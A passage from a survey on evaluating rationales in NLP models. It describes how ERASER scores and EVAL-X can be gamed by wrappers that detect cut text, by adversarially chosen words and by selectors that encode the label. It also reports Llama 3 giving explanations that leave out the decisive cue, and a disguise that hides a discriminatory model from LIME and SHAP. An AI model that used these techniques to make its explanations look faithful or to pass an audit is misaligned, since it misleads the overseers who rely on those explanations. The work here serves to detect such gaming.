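Overlap with the words people marked can't establish whether the model used the selected words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which reviews methods that score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, notes that methods that do well on tests of the model's behaviour often fail to find the words people marked. The mismatch alone doesn't show whether the method misidentified what the model used or the model didn't use the evidence.

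### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

ERASER's two faithfulness scores don't need human marks, only extra runs of the model. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on the full text x, and let r be the rationale. Then:

- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)
- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Suppose the model gives the positive label a probability of 0.90 from the full sentence, 0.80 from the four selected tokens alone, and 0.70 from the other six. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, which is good because the rationale alone almost reproduces the prediction. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, which is poor because "tan head" is still in the leftover text. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better, although some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both.

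A private code can score better than this on both measures. Suppose the selector signals a positive label by picking the period. When the input is only the period, the selector picks it again and the predictor still answers "positive", so sufficiency is close to zero. When the period is removed, the selector can't send its signal. If the probability of "positive" then falls from 0.99 to 0.50, comprehensiveness is 0.49.

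Selecting the entire text also gives perfect sufficiency, so sufficiency scores mean little unless the rationales being compared are about equally long. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) defines this kind of weakness for explanations that language models write about their own answers. A metric is α-gameable if some model scores at least α even though the words its explanation mentions are independent of the words that affect its prediction. One existing test inserts words into the input and checks whether the explanation mentions the ones that affected the prediction. A model that picks labels at random and repeats its whole input as the explanation gets a perfect score on this test.

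### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues showed that a developer can raise both of a model's ERASER scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary text. Their method works because a text reduced to its rationale, or with its rationale removed, looks different from a normal document.

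They trained a BERT classifier to recognise which kind of text it had received. With two labels there are five kinds: an ordinary text, a rationale for either label, and a text with the rationale for either label removed. A wrapper around the original model then responds as follows:

1. If the text is ordinary, it passes on the original model's output.
2. If the text is a rationale for some label, it gives that label a probability of 1.
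3. If the text has lost its rationale for some label, it gives that label a probability of 0.

For the beer sentence, m(x) would stay at 0.90, but m(r) would rise to 1 and the probability with the rationale removed would fall to 0. Comprehensiveness would rise from 0.20 to 0.90, even though the same four words would be highlighted.

Hsia and colleagues tried this with several ways of highlighting the top 10% of words. These are the comprehensiveness scores without and with the wrapper:

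| Highlighting method | Movies | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.28 → 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.31 → 0.77 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.10 → 0.75 |

With the wrapper, random highlights scored higher than any genuine method did without it. The paper prints identical random-word figures for Movies and another dataset, so those figures may contain a copying error, but the MultiRC figures support the same conclusion. Label F1 stayed at 92.4 on Movies. It dropped by up to 1.1 points on MultiRC because the wrapper sometimes misclassified an ordinary text as one with words removed.

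Sufficiency improved much less, by 0.05 on average on Movies, because the original model was already 85.8% confident given the rationales alone, which left little room to improve. It was also 77.7% confident given only the rest of the input, so the wrapper had far more room to raise comprehensiveness.

These experiments used ordinary classifiers with highlights added afterwards, but a select-then-predict model could game the scores in the same way, because its selector receives the whole input and could learn to recognise when text has been cut. The result doesn't discredit scores from honest research, since the cheating has to be deliberate, but it does rule out using the scores to audit a company that knows how the auditor will test its model.

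### Does sufficiency track how informative a rationale is?

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, examined sufficiency in models nobody had tried to rig. They calculated sufficiency for four fine-tuned language models, using human-marked rationales from six datasets. They reasoned that if a good score means a rationale is informative, the score should predict whether a model can learn from that rationale.

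They tested this in two ways. In the first, they trained a network to recognise which tokens belonged to the rationale, and its success was unrelated to sufficiency. In the second, they trained a classifier to pay more attention to the marked words. Across the datasets, BERT tended to gain more where sufficiency was better, but the correlation (−0.49) came from only six data points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.33).

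Individual texts showed the opposite pattern. For each model, Kamp and colleagues took the task where attention training had helped most and compared the 10% of texts with the worst sufficiency to the 10% with the best. The attention-trained BERT was correct 62 percentage points more often on the texts with the worst sufficiency. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. They conclude that the sufficiency score reflects how the surrounding text interacts with the rationale, and suggest renaming it "contextual impact".

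Part of that gap may come from how they calculate sufficiency, which uses the probability of the true label. If a model gives the true label a probability of only 0.2 on the full text, its prediction is wrong and its sufficiency can't exceed 0.2. A sufficiency of 0.6 requires a probability of at least 0.6 for the true label, which means the prediction was right. High scores will therefore go with correct predictions whatever the quality of the rationales.

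The scores for the same human rationales also depended heavily on the model. Averaged over each dataset, sufficiency was mostly positive for BERT and mostly negative for ModernBERT, which means ModernBERT was often more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text. Sufficiency may still help rank several explanations of one model's prediction, but a value such as 0.10 doesn't mean much by itself.

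### EVAL-X and the words that pass it

EVAL-X scores rationales with a separate predictor that is never trained on the selector's choices. Jethani and colleagues train this predictor on randomly masked inputs, as they do the one in REAL-X. The developer then gives it the rationales and measures its accuracy, its AUROC or the average log probability it assigns to the true label.

For the beer sentence, EVAL-X might give the four selected words a 0.85 probability of being positive, for a log score of −0.16. The period should get 0.50, for a log score of −0.69. EVAL-X exposed L2X's one-pixel code in the same way. Jethani and colleagues note that retraining a predictor on the selector's own masks would not expose the code, because the new predictor could learn it too.

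This check doesn't detect Hsia and colleagues' method, which predicts a label first and then shows words associated with it. For each word in the review, the method divides the word's frequency under that label by its frequency under the other, then shows the words with the highest ratios. Hsia and colleagues say EVAL-X has detected encoding if its accuracy is more than 10 points below the model's, which was 92.5% on Movies.

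| Words shown | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

Ten words, out of about 774 on average, were enough to pass. The margin was small, given that accuracy at ten words varied by about 5 points between training runs of EVAL-X. Twenty words passed comfortably.

Whether this counts as gaming depends on what EVAL-X is supposed to measure. Words such as "thick" and "lacing" do support a positive label, so they should score well, but a high score doesn't show that they caused the prediction.

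Another of their attacks selects words that are harder to defend as evidence. They trained four imitations of EVAL-X, which is easy because the training method and data are known, and searched each review for words that made the imitations output the desired label. A single word chosen this way led the real EVAL-X to the true label 84.0% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the model itself. The search can exploit EVAL-X's mistakes on such short inputs, which its training almost never includes. Puli and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a badly estimated EVAL-X gives a perfect score to an explanation of pure noise.

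### Encoding as conditional dependence

Puli and colleagues set out to define what EVAL-X should be detecting. Let v be a particular mask and X_v the values it shows. Let E_v be 1 if the selector picks that mask and 0 if it picks another. The selector encodes if, for some rationales that it actually produces,

Y is not independent of E_v, given X_v

Someone who already knows the selected values could still learn more about the label from the fact that the selector chose them. This is essentially what Oosterhuis and colleagues call label leakage.

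Their main example has three features, a, b and c, each the result of a fair coin toss. The label has a 90% chance of equalling a if c is 1, and a 90% chance of equalling b if c is 0. The selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c.

Suppose the rationale is a = 1. The label is 1 in 70% of all cases where a is 1, but in 90% of those where the selector shows a, because that choice implies that c is 1. This 20-point difference is the encoding. The rationale looks normal because a is relevant, but a user couldn't tell why a mattered here and not elsewhere.

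An honest rationale would show c along with a or b. The two selectors score as follows under EVAL-X:

| Selector | Accuracy | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a or b, hides c | 90% | −0.44 |
| Shows a or b, and c | 90% | −0.33 |

The log score can separate a sound rationale from a gamed one, but accuracy can't, because EVAL-X predicts the same label whether it gives that label a probability of 0.7 or 0.9. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several encoding selectors matched the best possible accuracy and AUROC. Hsia and colleagues judged their attacks on these two measures, so the log score might have been harder to game.

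Puli and colleagues prove that only a selector that doesn't encode can reach the highest possible log score, a guarantee that the other two scores lack. They call this weak detection, because it doesn't cover selectors that fall short of the maximum. If the developer allows only one feature, the selector that hides c still scores −0.44, while one that always shows a scores −0.61, so the encoding selector ranks higher under EVAL-X. ROAR, an older test that removes the selected features and retrains a predictor on the rest, doesn't achieve even weak detection. Once a or b is removed in this example, the remaining features don't predict the label, so the encoding selector gets ROAR's best score.

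### What STRIPE-X guarantees

STRIPE-X, their own score, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X log score − α · φ

Here φ is the average mutual information between the label and E_v given the selected values. It is zero exactly when the selector doesn't encode. In the coin example, φ is about 0.10 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). With α at 20, the value used throughout the paper, the score of the selector that hides c drops from −0.44 to about −2.5.

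A selector that doesn't encode cannot score below −H(Y), the negative of the label's overall uncertainty, which is −0.69 for two equally common labels. If the estimates are accurate, a lower score therefore indicates encoding. Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding selector and any non-encoding one, a large enough α gives the encoding selector the lower score, a property they call strong detection.

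The less a selector encodes, the larger α must be, and no fixed value is large enough for every selector. At α = 20 with balanced labels, any selector that encodes more than about 0.035 nats will score below −0.69. But a selector that encodes 0.02 nats and has an EVAL-X score of −0.20 would get −0.60 and pass.

The score was tested on images made of four patches, with two colors on the left and two animal pictures on the right. The label is whether one of the pictures shows a dog, and the color in the top left determines which picture to use.

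| What the selector shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The color and the picture that counts | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom picture | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A color patch whose position signals the label | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the predicted label | Yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The picture that counts, without the color | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |

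EVAL-X ranks two of the three encoding selectors above the non-encoding selector that always shows the bottom picture, while STRIPE-X scores all three encoding selectors below −0.69. When limited to one patch, REAL-X chose the same patch on every image as the selector in the last row.

A large α also magnifies errors in estimating φ. The selector that always shows the bottom picture has a margin of 0.08, so overestimating φ by 0.004 nats would wrongly flag it. φ is hard to estimate accurately for long text, because one has to model how likely the selector is to pick each mask, and in a film review of 774 tokens almost every mask will be unique. STRIPE-X has so far worked on four patches and on two-sentence reviews built from a template, so it hasn't been shown to detect encoding in the datasets most of this research uses.

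### Encoding in a language model's explanations

The template reviews tested Llama 3, an open language model from Meta. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another, as in "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." It ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. Llama 3 had to judge the sentiment about the film and list the words that explained its judgment.

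Llama 3 gave "hollow" as the explanation when the review ended with "that is it", and "resplendent" when the ending reversed the adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the ending that determined which adjective applied. The ending plays the same role here as c in the coin example.

Puli and colleagues generated 10,000 reviews and kept the 8,136 in which Llama 3 used one of its five most common selections. The EVAL-X score was −0.497 and φ was 0.114, so STRIPE-X was −2.78, far below −0.69.

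The prompt asked the model to include every word it had looked at, but also to select as few words as possible. The second instruction may partly explain why the model left out the ending. Either way, a reader given only "hollow" wouldn't learn that the ending could have reversed the judgment.

### How UAT2E's metrics measure damage

The metrics for UAT2E compare rationales before and after an attack. Suppose the attacker inserts "yet" and "first" into the beer sentence. The selector now picks "thick", "lacing" and "yet", but the label stays positive.

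| Metric | How Zhang and colleagues calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Rationale F1 | Tokens both selected and marked, divided by tokens either selected or marked | 3/6 before, 2/6 after |
| Relative loss of overlap | The fall in Gold Rationale F1, divided by its value before the attack | 0.33 |
| Attack capture rate | Share of inserted tokens that the selector picks | 1/2 |
| Rationale shift F1 | Share of the old rationale that the selector still picks | 2/4 |
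| Shift F1 on annotation | The same, counting only tokens that people marked | 2/3 |

Two of these names don't match their formulas. The formula for "Gold Rationale F1" is intersection over union, and the formula for "shift F1" is recall.

The choice of formula changes how serious an attack appears. In the example, a true F1 would fall from 0.67 to 0.50, a loss of a quarter instead of a third. SPECTRA's overlap on beer reviews fell from 38.6 to 26.9, a loss of 30%. If those figures are intersection over union, as the formula implies, the corresponding F1 scores would be about 56 and 42, a loss of 24%. Comparing the reported figures directly with F1 scores from other papers would then also make SPECTRA's rationales look worse than they were.

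Recall can miss a shift in the rationale because it ignores added tokens. If the attack made the selector pick all 12 tokens, the new rationale would contain all of the old one and the shift score would be a perfect 1, although the new rationale would no longer explain anything. A true F1 would be 0.50. The capture rate would reflect the inserted tokens but not the extra original ones, so a developer also needs to check the rationale's length.

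Overlap can completely miss a shift in the rationale. If the selector moves from "thick lacing" to "huge tan", it picks two marked words both times, so its overlap stays the same even though both words have changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, so they report the shift separately.

They average all of these rationale metrics only over examples whose predicted label stayed the same, because a flipped label usually comes with a larger change in the rationale. This suits an attack meant to preserve labels, but it excludes what may be the worst damage, and two models' averages can cover different reviews. With two labels, their formula for the change in accuracy shows how many examples are excluded, because it counts every prediction that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

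### Testing the metrics on known answers

A metric for rationales is easier to trust if it gives the right result in cases where the answer is known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for testing this. The researcher adds an artificial shortcut to the training data, such as a word that always accompanies one label, and checks that the trained model relies on it. A sound explanation should then rank that word near the top. Human marks alone can't provide this kind of known answer. Chang and colleagues' added commas and Azzolin and colleagues' planted rationales work in a similar way.

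*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) applies the idea to deliberate deception. It repeats an attack by Slack and colleagues that disguises a discriminatory model so that LIME and SHAP show the sensitive feature as unimportant. Like Hsia and colleagues' wrapper, the disguise works by detecting the artificial inputs that the explanation method creates. The study tests whether three quality metrics score the correct explanation higher than the manipulated ones, and one of them, AXE, always did. Nobody appears to have tried AXE on select-then-predict models, where the rationale is also the predictor's input.

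The metrics differ both in the faults they detect and in what they require:

| Metric | Detects | Misses | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with human marks | Punctuation codes, off-topic selections | Codes made of sensible phrases, whether the model used the text | Human marks |
| Sufficiency and comprehensiveness | Selections that barely affect an honest model | Private codes, models that recognise cut text | Extra runs of the model |
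| EVAL-X | Codes made of uninformative features | Real evidence chosen to match a label, hidden features like c | Training one predictor per dataset |
| STRIPE-X | Any substantial encoding, if the estimates are accurate | Weak encoding, and so far untested on long text | EVAL-X and a model of the selector's choices |
| UAT2E's metrics | Rationales that change under attack | Rationales that were bad from the start, damage when the label flips | An attacker with access to a model, human marks for some scores |

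Soundness measures whether a hostile selector can mislead the predictor, while EST checks whether restoring other parts of the input changes the label.

Overlap with human marks is the only metric in the table suited to finding spurious correlations. A model that selects praise for the taste to explain an appearance rating in the raw beer reviews can have good sufficiency and a high EVAL-X score without encoding anything, because EVAL-X learns the same correlation from the same reviews. A person would mark only the words about appearance, so low overlap would reveal the mistake. But human marks are the most expensive requirement in the table, and the beer reviews have almost none for negative ratings.
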